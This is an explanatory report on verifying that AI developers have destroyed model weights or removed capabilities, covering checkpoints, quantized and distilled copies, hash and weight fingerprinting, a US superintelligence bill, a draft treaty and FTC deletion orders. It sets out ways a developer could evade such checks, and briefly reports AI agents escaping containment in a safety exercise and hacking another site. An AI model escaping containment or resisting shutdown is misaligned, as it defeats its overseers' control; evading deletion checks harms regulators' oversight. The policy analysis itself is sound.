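# Verifying that an AI developer has removed a capability or destroyed a model's weights

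## What has to be shown when a model is deleted or altered

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a set of computer files containing numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. The weights take up most of the space. The developer produces them through training, in which a program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights so that it predicts slightly better. Anyone who copies the files to a machine with suitable chips has the complete model, and the original is unchanged.

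Some laws, court orders and draft treaties now call for AI developers to destroy a model or remove a dangerous capability from it. The developer then has to convince an outside party (the verifier) that it has done so. This is hard mainly because a model rarely exists in only one place.

### The many copies of one model

During training, a developer periodically saves the weights so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. Each saved copy, or checkpoint, is a working model, and the late ones are nearly as capable as the final model. Backup systems copy the checkpoints, often to another building. Once training ends, the developer loads the final weights onto as many machines as it needs to serve its customers.

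Other versions of a model are derived copies, which are new files with altered weights that keep most of what the original could do. Fine-tuning produces one through a further, shorter round of training that adapts the model to some purpose. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) counts fine-tuning among the most common changes after release. Pruning removes weights or whole structures to make the model smaller. Quantization rounds the weights to coarser values that take up less space, which changes numbers throughout the file but leaves the model working much as before. Users also merge models by blending their weights.

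Derived copies appear quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). The programmer Willison (2026) noted on 27 July that the files came to 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and that seven providers were already selling access. By 5 August a third party had posted a version compressed by rounding the weights, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, at 899 gibibytes (about 965 gigabytes). The conversion took 35 to 40 minutes on one machine with eight chips and used no training data. QuantTrio confirmed that the compressed model loads and writes text but ran no formal benchmark, so nobody has measured how much ability the model lost.

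### Destroying weights and removing a capability

A developer keeps a promise to destroy a model's weights when no working copy of the weight files remains. A verifier could in principle check this without knowing anything about what the model could do.

When a developer removes a capability, the model still exists. The developer changes its weights, using a family of techniques known as unlearning, and claims that it can no longer do something, such as help someone make a pathogen. Checking this claim involves both how the model responds to a tester's ordinary requests and what somebody could make it do after a little retraining. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged the unlearning techniques of the time insufficient. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) warns that an edited model can pass every test of its outputs while the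 information stays in its earlier layers.

A promise to remove a capability from a model includes a promise to delete the original weights, though people tend to discuss the two separately. Before altering the model, the developer had an unaltered version with the dangerous capability, and presumably backups of it. Unless the developer deletes all of those copies, it still has the capability. Testing only the altered model therefore leaves part of the promise unchecked.

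Suspending access to a model is different from deleting its weights or removing a capability. A suspended model stops answering requests, which any customer can confirm by sending one. But the developer still has the weights, so staff may go on using them, and the service can resume as soon as someone reloads the files. From outside, a suspended model looks the same as a destroyed one, so evidence that a model has been suspended does not show that its weights have been destroyed. Suspension also works only if the developer has not shared the weights. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) treats sharing weights with the public or a known partner as a release that nobody can withdraw, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes the same view of published models.

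### The four questions

Whatever the promise, a verifier has four things to find out:

1. Identity: which model is this?
2. Erasure: is this copy gone?
3. Completeness: were there other copies?
4. Irreversibility: can anyone restore the model, or the ability?

The developer should establish the identity of what it destroys, because it could destroy the wrong model, such as an early checkpoint or a weaker model from the same family, by accident or on purpose. Before any destruction starts, it should hand over a baseline declaration that lists everything due for destruction. It should also link the listed files to the model that people actually used, for instance by showing that they give the same answers as the public service did.

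To prove that it has erased a model's weights, a developer has to show what happened to the storage medium. On most computers, the ordinary delete command removes a file's entry from an index but leaves the data in place until something overwrites it. The verifier therefore needs to see the drive overwritten or shredded, or to have a measurement that would have come out differently if the data were still there. If the developer promised to remove a capability, the equivalent is to show that every machine in service now runs the altered weights.

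Completeness is a different sort of claim from identity and erasure, because no one can observe the absence of a copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a party has declared and ruling out anything it has not. Identity and erasure fall under the first, since they concern declared copies, and completeness falls under the second. It can only be shown by elimination, which means listing every place the weights could have gone and explaining why they are not there.

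Irreversibility is a matter of degree, because almost any deleted model or removed capability can be rebuilt by someone with enough money. Verification therefore shouldn't require that restoration be impossible. A sensible assessment would state how much data, how many chips and how many months restoration would take, and whether anyone would notice it.

### What a hash can settle

The standard way to identify a file is by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a different one. The software-security group OpenSSF has a format for signing models that lists every file in a model with its hash and covers the whole list with one digital signature. A baseline declaration could take the same form. On the day of destruction, the verifier would recompute the hashes, and if they match, the files are identical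 to those listed.

The same sensitivity makes hashes nearly useless for finding copies. If an inspector searched a developer's storage for files with the listed hashes, the search would miss a copy in which the developer had changed a single bit in one weight out of a trillion, even though nobody could tell that copy from the original in use. A hash can also change without any intent to deceive. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) mention in *modelDNA* that converting certain models between two common file formats reorders some of their rows, which alone changes the hash.

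The value of a hash record also depends on who keeps it. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that its hash records reveal tampering only when compared with a trusted list, and cannot expose tampering by an operator who controls both the file and its recorded hash. One remedy is to deposit the hashes elsewhere early on. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives, as one example of a rule that states might agree on, a requirement that developers cryptographically commit every checkpoint to an independent body by depositing a fingerprint that fixes the contents without revealing them. This stops a developer from later altering the record of a checkpoint it reported, but does not reveal checkpoints it never reported.

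For derived copies the verifier has to compare the weights themselves. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, do this for networks built as a stack of blocks. For each block they multiply the matrix of weights leading out by the matrix leading in, which gives a square matrix *M* of width *d*. Independently trained models share a component of *M* that lies along the identity matrix *I*, so they subtract it and keep the remainder,

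*R* = *M* − (tr *M* / *d*) *I*,

where tr *M* is the sum of the diagonal entries. They then take the cosine similarity between the two models' remainders and average it over the blocks. Relatives score near 1 and strangers near 0. On 45 pairs of small language models, 21 of them related, the score separated the two groups perfectly, even where the relative had gone through fine-tuning, pruning or quantization. These models had about 30 million parameters, some thirty thousand times fewer than a trillion, and the method works only between models with the same number and width of blocks.

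The comparison also needs the original weights, which is a problem when the aim is to destroy them. Bin Adil and Aamir have built a tool that looks promising here, although they designed it to trace the parentage of the nearly three million model repositories on Hugging Face. It samples the weights at fixed positions and stores a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes, far too little to rebuild the model. On one of the tool's measures, a four-bit copy of a seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.998 against its parent, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. A verifier could keep such a fingerprint after the model was deleted and test suspect files against it. But Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that the tool can withstand a determined evader, and a developer with something to hide could encrypt the file so that it resembles random noise and matches nothing.

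### Why completeness is the hardest

All of this presupposes that the verifier has found the suspect file. How likely is that? Take a model with one trillion parameters. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes (16 bits), and a quantized copy may use four bits, which is half a byte:

10¹² weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

10¹² weights × ½ byte = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes = 500 gigabytes

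Five hundred gigabytes fits on an ordinary laptop drive. A good portable drive can copy that much in a little over eight minutes, at a gigabyte per second.

The sizes of real files match the calculation. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to running an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, lists a lossless version at 595 gigabytes, since Moonshot released most of the weights at four bits and the rest at sixteen. A version at roughly two bits takes 340 gigabytes. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 2.41 rather than 1.84, but someone hiding a copy may well accept that loss.

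Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). The essay *If you can't trust then verify* adds that they X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. The scheme depended on missiles having a minimum size. A missile also sits in one place, and making another takes a factory, so each one destroyed reduces the stockpile. Model weights can fit in a container of any size, and anyone who keeps one copy can make a thousand more within a day. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list three other differences between arms control and AI: AI chips have civilian uses, inspectors' salaries cannot match the industry's, and the technology changes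 too fast for fixed protocols. Copying seems a more serious obstacle to verifying deletion than any of these.

Scher and Thiergart suggest two ways to make it possible to know how many copies of a model exist. One is security strict enough that the weights never leave the data centre where the developer trained them, and the other is encryption that only certain chips can undo. They estimate that the first would take one to five years of work, and they doubt that current chips are secure enough for the second. Both have to be in place before anyone could make a stray copy, so neither helps much with an existing model that has been handled in the usual way.

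Monitoring AI chips is of limited help in finding a hidden copy of a model, because a stored copy draws no power and occupies no chips. Even when the copy is in use, monitoring may not reveal it. Baker and colleagues design their scheme to oversee thousands of chips running for months, and the compressed Kimi K3 runs on eight. Mass deployment of a hidden model would probably be noticed, but a small team consulting one would not. Baker and colleagues also include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their layers of verification. They note that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on whether the accomplices can lie undetected. Both methods are less likely to expose a hidden copy than a secret training run, because training a large model takes a great many accomplices and one person can keep a drive.

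### Routes back to a destroyed model

Even if every copy of the weights is gone, the developer may still have the training data, code and chips needed to train the model again. The new weights will usually differ because training involves chance, but the model's abilities should be much the same. An order that covers only the weights therefore sets the developer back by roughly the time and money a training run takes. To set it back further, the order has to cover the data too, or the verifier has to monitor the chips afterwards.

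Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee, and developers now commonly use it to produce synthetic training data. It can extract abilities faster and at lower cost than building them from scratch, according to Kobie (2026) in *What is AI distillation?*, a report on a warning by US security agencies about Chinese companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

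Deleting a model does not delete its outputs. If each of those exchanges ran to a thousand words, about six kilobytes of text, the whole collection would come to roughly 100 gigabytes, a fifth of the size of the compressed trillion-parameter model above. A developer that kept its logs could destroy every copy of the weights, pass any inspection of its drives, and train a student on the logs the following month. The student would approximate the original model, performing well where the logs are dense and less well elsewhere. The comparison methods described earlier would not link the two models. Thakur and Khoury class a student trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher even if it imitates the teacher's outputs perfectly, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no forensic study of weights can detect distillation.

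The ability may also turn up elsewhere even if nobody cheats. Lawfare quotes DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as writing that its V4 model trails the best models by about three to six months. If that gap is typical, destroying one company's model removes an ability from the world only briefly, although that company may still lose it.

### Who is checking, and against whom

How good the answers need to be depends on the verifier's access and on what the other side is able to do about it.

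A regulator can usually demand documents from a company, question its staff under penalty and fine it for lying. The company seldom controls the makers of its chips, and it cannot stop an unhappy engineer from resigning and talking. So a regulator can get some value from self-certification, the developer's own signed statement that it deleted what it had to, because signing gives somebody a reason to be careful.

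A court hearing a lawsuit has similar powers, but over a narrower range of matters. Its orders bind the parties to the case, and it mostly examines what the developer's opponent raises. The opponent has a strong incentive to investigate thoroughly, but is often a competitor or critic to whom the developer can reasonably refuse to show its weights. An expert whom both sides accept may therefore inspect them instead.

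A state verifying a rival's compliance has only the access that a treaty grants. The rival can order engineers to keep quiet, tamper with hardware before inspectors arrive and use its intelligence service to support the deception. An engineer's statement that she wiped the drives has some value to an official who can prosecute her for perjury, but almost none to a foreign government. Scher and Thiergart write with this kind of adversary in mind, as do Baker and colleagues. In arms control, states dealing with a single rival have preferred to send their own inspectors. Using a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral agreements used an institution's inspectors in nearly half of cases.

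Methods that would satisfy a rival state should also satisfy a regulator, though they may be more burdensome than a regulator needs. Scher and Thiergart say that many of their methods carry over to domestic rules. Methods designed for a regulator, however, may not satisfy a rival state. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still conclude that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years, given purpose-built monitoring hardware and a jointly trusted facility to process the results. Their conclusion covers only what happens inside data centres, so it does not extend to copies of a model's weights stored on a drive elsewhere.

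## Bills and draft treaties that would require removal or destruction

On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would have a federal agency supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of whole models. The bill has not become law, and *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (Joey Cappelletti, Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027, but later bills may reuse its wording. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" to ban AI that builds better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Act, Del Schlangen reports in the libertarian magazine Reason.

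### What the Act would require

The Act defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, 2026). It would ban anyone from building or deploying such a system. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it (Allison Mollenkamp, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026).

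Another prohibition could affect models that already exist. The Act lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Schlangen writes that the Act bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of these traits, and that the ban covers use inside the company as well as public release.

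Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is a short summary of a bill under which a new agency would monitor the most capable systems at every stage of their life. They published it on 3 September, before the full text was out, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. The agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who violate or try to circumvent the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means the state dissolves the company.

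### What supervision would have to cover

Sanders and Casar give no detail in the summary on inspection, evidence, deadlines or copies. "Supervise" could mean, for example, that an official with a list of hashes watches the shredding, or that the official receives a signed letter from the developer a month later. Watching the shredding would largely settle whether the listed copies were erased. The letter would be self-certification, which the US Federal Trade Commission has already accepted in some of its model-deletion orders.

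Identifying which models must be destroyed is also difficult, because the Act defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The department has to test a model before it knows whether the Act covers it, and two competent laboratories could disagree about the result. If it does, someone still has to work out which files in the developer's storage contain that model.

The compute threshold for the pause is easier to check, because a training run of that size is hard to hide. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training:

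10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

A month's work on 10,000 chips leaves electricity bills, job logs and many witnesses. But the threshold can miss a model produced by distillation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) of training text. A student model with 30 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of a larger model's output, would take 1.8 × 10²³ operations, less than a fiftieth of the threshold. It would probably be much weaker than its teacher. If the department found the student model, it could still ban it for displaying a listed trait.

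The ban on possession is the Act's most useful provision for completeness, because it makes keeping a stray copy an offence in itself, wherever the copy is and whether or not anyone runs it. If a law forbids only development and deployment, a developer that keeps an old checkpoint has arguably done neither. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason. Recklessness in American criminal law generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so an executive who signed off on a destruction without having anyone search the backups might be liable even if nobody could prove they meant to keep a copy. The penalties therefore give developers a reason to search properly, but they don't help the department check whether developers have done so.

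The size of the penalties may discourage disclosure. A company that finds a forgotten backup a year after declaring everything destroyed can report it and risk dissolution, or wipe the drive and keep quiet. Quite a few would keep quiet, and the department would then never learn that the first declaration was wrong, or whether anyone had copied the backup in the meantime. An amnesty for prompt reporting would help, though the sponsors' summary doesn't mention one. Dissolving a company could also make remaining copies harder to find, since the engineers who know where they are would move to different employers.

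A developer can list only the copies it knows about, and the sponsors' account of a recent breach suggests that this knowledge can be poor. Axios reported that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The reports describe agents breaking into other systems, and neither mentions weights leaving OpenAI. Still, if a company can miss that much activity on its own machines for that long, its baseline declaration needs to be checked against independent evidence, such as network records held by a third party.

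Support for the ban among some AI developers' staff would help the department, because an executive who wanted to keep a secret checkpoint would have to hide it from the people best placed to report it. ABC News reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the bill by name.

### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

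The summary's definition of superintelligence covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks. Stan and Cappelletti describe the definition in the introduced bill more briefly, without this wording. The phrase is a legal test of irreversibility, and a fairly good one in outline, because an altered model still counts as superintelligence if somebody could easily undo the change. Otherwise, a developer could train a superintelligent model, lightly train it further to refuse hard questions, and declare that it no longer exhibits the forbidden abilities.

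The summary doesn't specify whose effort determines whether an ability can be restored "easily". If restoring it takes 10²³ operations, one per cent of the Act's threshold for advanced AI, the job would take about seven hours on the 10,000 chips above and about a year on a single machine with eight such chips. The same altered model would be easy to restore for the company that made it and hard for a hobbyist who downloads it. If the aim is to keep the developer itself from having the ability, the test should be based on the developer's own resources, which makes it very strict. A developer also has the original training data and staff who know exactly what they removed.

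A model that passed the test in January could also fail it in June, with its weights unchanged, if researchers published an easier way to restore lost abilities. The department would have to retest old models or set a standard in advance that specifies how many computing operations, how much data and how many days of skilled work the restoration attempt may use. A fixed standard would be easier to enforce, but developers would learn to do just enough to pass it.

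"Modified" is also unclear. Fine-tuning plainly modifies a model, but giving it a web browser, letting it work on each problem for longer, or running a thousand cooperating copies can all help it achieve more without changing its weights. A tester who examined only the weights would miss these gains.

The phrase also has a limited scope. In the summary, it appears in the first definition, about matching humans across many tasks, but not in the second, about disempowering humanity, or in the duty to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. So if a company removed a model's ability to mount cyberattacks, and an afternoon of retraining restored it, nothing in the summary clearly makes that removal inadequate. The department would see cases like this most often, because a model can be capable of hacking without being superintelligent.

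The phrase also does not help once a model has been destroyed, because no system is left to modify. Training the model again would break the ban on development, but the ban could be enforced only if someone detected the training.

### How many models would the Act cover?

Schlangen mainly objects that the Act would outlaw models already in use. He quotes the sponsors' September press release, which described current models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI". The Act lists both traits. He allows that people could argue over whether AI is "greatly" accelerating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research and development, which may or may not count as "greatly".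 But the Act also covers the capacity to "automate" research, with no such qualifier. Schlangen adds that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, which Casar most wants to ban, and that it appears to punish systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done.

The last complaint seems weak, since laws on explosives and pathogens do the same. The complaint about breadth is stronger, and it affects verification. If the traits cover most leading models, the department will have to supervise removal or destruction for all of them, along with their checkpoints and derived copies. Some of those models have public weights. If Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 displays a listed trait, every American who has a copy of its weights possesses a banned system, and no baseline declaration could list all those people. The department might be able to finish the job under a narrower definition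 that covered a dozen closed models.

Other critics object to the ban as a whole. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, called it "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

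Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he too expects medical breakthroughs from the technology. The compute threshold supports his claim about the pause, but it does less to answer Schlangen, who objects to the list of traits. The sponsors seem to accept Schlangen's premise that today's models can already do these things, but they see it as a reason for a law. They also argue that the companies cannot be left to police themselves. In their press release, they note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell short, and they accuse all three of doing nothing meaningful to back up those promises. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments, set by each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry".

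### A draft treaty built around chips

The US cannot enforce its laws on a copy of a model held in another country. The Act would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and some people in the technology industry told Casar that they oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that proposed that developers deposit fingerprints of every checkpoint, published a full draft of such an agreement in November 2025. The agreement is meant to delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely.

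The draft relies much less on destruction than the Act does. It would stop new training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold, and further training of existing models above 10²³. Current models judged safe could stay in use. A technical body set up by the member states would check compliance, mostly by tracking AI chips and verifying how they are used.

The limit on further training is easier to apply than the Act's word "easily". Inspectors can measure whether anyone has used more than a stated amount of computation to modify a model, without having to judge how hard it would be to restore an ability. But a fixed limit permits any modification below it, and restoring an ability that someone has only hidden may take far less than 10²³ operations.

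Chip tracking is also better suited to preventing a forbidden model than to getting rid of one, because it could detect the training run that produces the model but not a checkpoint saved before inspectors arrived.

### Laws that take a model off the market

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law. There would be no weights to destroy unless someone broke such a law, but the authorities would then need a rule for what happens to them.

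The European Union's AI Act is already in force, and Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, with fines for refusing. The Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider could do all of this and still have every checkpoint, and returning a model to its provider leaves the weights with the party that a destruction order would take them from.

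A US order in June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers could see that the service had stopped, but not whether Anthropic still had the weights.

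## Deletion orders from the US Federal Trade Commission and the courts

When US regulators have ordered a company to delete a model, they have relied mainly on the company's own statement that it did so. Facebook had taken the same approach to the deletion of personal data a few years earlier, with poor results.

### Facebook's deletion certificates

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz to collect data from Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, which could also read their friends' information. Facebook later put the total number of people affected at up to 87 million. Kogan's company passed data to SCL Group, the parent of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. After the Guardian reported this in December 2015, Facebook banned the app and told the people who held the data to delete it.

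Facebook listed their replies in written answers to the US Senate in 2018. Kogan signed a certificate of deletion in June 2016 and named the others who had received data. A representative of the University of Toronto signed in July. Christopher Wylie, who had left SCL and founded his own company, signed in August. SCL's lawyers wrote in September that the company had deleted everything. Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, signed a certificate on SCL's behalf in April 2017, sixteen months after the Guardian's story.

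In March 2018 Wylie told the Observer that Facebook had only asked him to tick a box on a form and post it back, and had done nothing to check. The New York Times reported that copies of the data still existed and that its journalists had seen some of the raw files. Facebook sent forensic auditors to Cambridge Analytica's offices only after Wylie had spoken out. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, told the auditors to leave because they might compromise its own investigation. It later seized 31 servers and about 700 terabytes of data. Late in March Channel 4 News found personality profiles of about 136,000 people in Colorado still in circulation. The regulator later fined Facebook £500,000 and found, among other things, that the company had not done enough after December 2015 to make sure the holders deleted the data.

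Facebook learned who had the data from Kogan, so it would never have sent a letter to anyone he left off his list. Signing a false certificate also carried little legal risk, because it might have broken an agreement with Facebook but was not a sworn statement to a court or government agency. The Colorado file contained profiles calculated from Facebook data, which a search for Kogan's original files would have missed, much as a search by hash misses a quantized copy of a model.

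### From data to models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy the Facebook data and any algorithms or equations derived from it. The company had entered insolvency the year before and did not contest the case, so the order probably changed little. Kogan and Nix settled separately and also agreed to delete the data and work derived from it. Both had already signed deletion certificates for Facebook, but the FTC could take them to court if they did not comply.

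The FTC then applied the remedy to companies that were still in business, starting in 2021 with Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought this was the first time the agency had required a company to delete work product derived from improperly obtained data, although the Cambridge Analytica order came earlier. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy any models or algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' permission. Orders against the camera maker Ring and the education platform Edmodo in 2023, and the antivirus company Avast in 2024, also required the companies to delete algorithms or models.

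The FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid went further than the others in requiring complete deletion. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff wrongly confronted customers whom the system had misidentified. The FTC banned it from using the technology for five years and ordered it to delete the images and anything developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. A retailer usually gets such a system from a vendor, which may well hold images, or models trained on them, that the retailer cannot reach. But Rite Aid could meet the third-party requirement by sending an instruction, and it had no way to search a vendor's servers to check that the vendor had complied.

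### The Everalbum order, step by step

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which made the app Ever, had used customers' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses under the name Paravision. It also alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but had kept them. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the FTC, the commissioners voted 4-0 to finalise the settlement. The order dates from 7 May 2021.

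The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to destroy all "Affected Work Product", meaning any model or algorithm "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users. Biometric information includes ordinary photographs of faces, so the order covers a model if even one user's face photo was used to develop it.

This definition depends on how the company made the model, which is hard to determine from the weights. An engineer given two face-recognition models, only one of them trained on Ever photos, would struggle to tell from the files which was which. The main evidence is the training records, which Everalbum held. The order also did not require a baseline declaration, so Everalbum did not have to tell the FTC how many affected models it had, name them, or record their hashes before deleting them.

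The company had 90 days, until 5 August 2021, to destroy the models and send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming that it had done so. It had the same 90 days to delete the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of individual faces) of users who had not consented to them, and 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It could keep anything that another law or a court required it to. If it did, it had to describe in the statement what it was keeping and under which obligation, and send another sworn statement within 30 days of the obligation ending.

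Everalbum also had to give the FTC a full compliance report a year after the order. By then it had renamed itself Paravision, and its chief executive, Doug Aley, swore to the report on 5 May 2022. The report is public because a non-profit, the World Privacy Forum, asked the FTC to publish it. The non-profit's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* explains that the group wanted such reports published routinely, so that people would not need to file freedom-of-information requests, and that the agency agreed to publish Everalbum's.

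The report is ten pages long, and much of it repeats the text of the order. Paravision describes the deletion in one sentence, writing that it submitted timely statements "confirming it deleted the data required" under the three deletion clauses. It does not say how many models it destroyed, where it had stored them, how staff erased them or what happened to the backups. The earlier sworn statements may have more detail, but the company did not attach them. It did attach about thirty signed forms in which employees acknowledge receiving the order. The published record is therefore much stronger evidence that employees received the order than that the company carried it out.

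The account also leaves out customers' copies. Paravision sells AI models to businesses and governments, and a buyer that installed an affected model on its own machines could still have had it in August 2021. The order, unlike Rite Aid's, does not require the company to contact third parties.

Aley did swear that Paravision had not trained its current products on any information collected through Ever. This is narrower than the order. A developer can use an old model to label photos for a new one, or to check the new one's answers, without training the new model on the old photos. A model made that way arguably counts as "developed in part using" the forbidden data. There is no sign that Paravision did this, but the sworn statement would be true even if it had.

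### What the FTC could have inspected

The order gave the FTC several ways to get more information. It could demand further sworn reports, or records to inspect and copy, and the company had ten days to respond. It could interview anyone affiliated with the company who agreed to talk, with a lawyer present if they wished. Its staff could pose as customers or suppliers. The FTC also kept its ordinary legal power to compel documents and testimony. The company had to keep "all records necessary to demonstrate full compliance".

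With these powers, an official could have asked for a list of training runs and the images used in each, the deletion logs, the invoices from storage providers, and the names of customers who had received each model. The official could have easily checked whether the company's storage had shrunk by comparing invoices from before and after August 2021. The order does not give inspectors a right to enter the building or examine a drive, although the FTC could have tried to get that right through a court. In its report, Paravision mentions no follow-up request and only promises to comply with the monitoring section.

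Much of this evidence becomes less useful over time. The order runs until 2041, but the company had to keep each record for only five years, so it could lawfully discard its deletion logs from August 2021 in August 2026. The usual limit on federal prosecutions is also five years, so a false statement sworn in the summer of 2021 probably can no longer be prosecuted as perjury. Civil liability lasts longer, because the FTC Act treats each day of a continuing failure to obey an order as a separate violation, but someone would first have to find the surviving model.

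### Clarifai deletes models without an order

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, which makes facial-recognition software. Some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai at the time. The FTC began investigating after a New York Times article in 2019 and settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas in March 2026.

The settlement does not appear to require anyone to delete anything. The terms announced by the FTC prohibit the two companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. McDermott's *FTC alleges dating app overshared with third parties* (2026), a law firm's summary, also lists annual compliance reports for ten years and a duty to keep records, but no deletion requirement. Clarifai was not a party to the settlement, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

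Clarifai still deleted the material, after some Democrats had criticised the settlement as too weak. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had also deleted any models it had built from the photos and had not shared the material with anyone else. The deletion was legally voluntary, although it plainly came under political pressure.

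The statement about the data went to a federal agency, and lying to a federal agency is a crime. The statement about the models, which matters most for AI, had weaker legal backing because it went to one member of Congress. The same criminal law applies to Congress only for certain formal matters, such as committee investigations, and may well not cover a reply to a single representative's office. Reuters asked how many models Clarifai had deleted and how long they had been in use, and got no answer. Twelve years had passed since the transfer, long enough for a company to build new models on top of old ones, and the phrase "any models trained on the data" may not cover those.

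The case also gives some reason to doubt a company's word. The FTC alleged that OkCupid and Match had taken extensive steps since 2014 to conceal the data sharing, including trying to obstruct the investigation. It also had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information. Most companies under a deletion order received it because a regulator thought they had misled somebody.

### Pirated books and the models that stay

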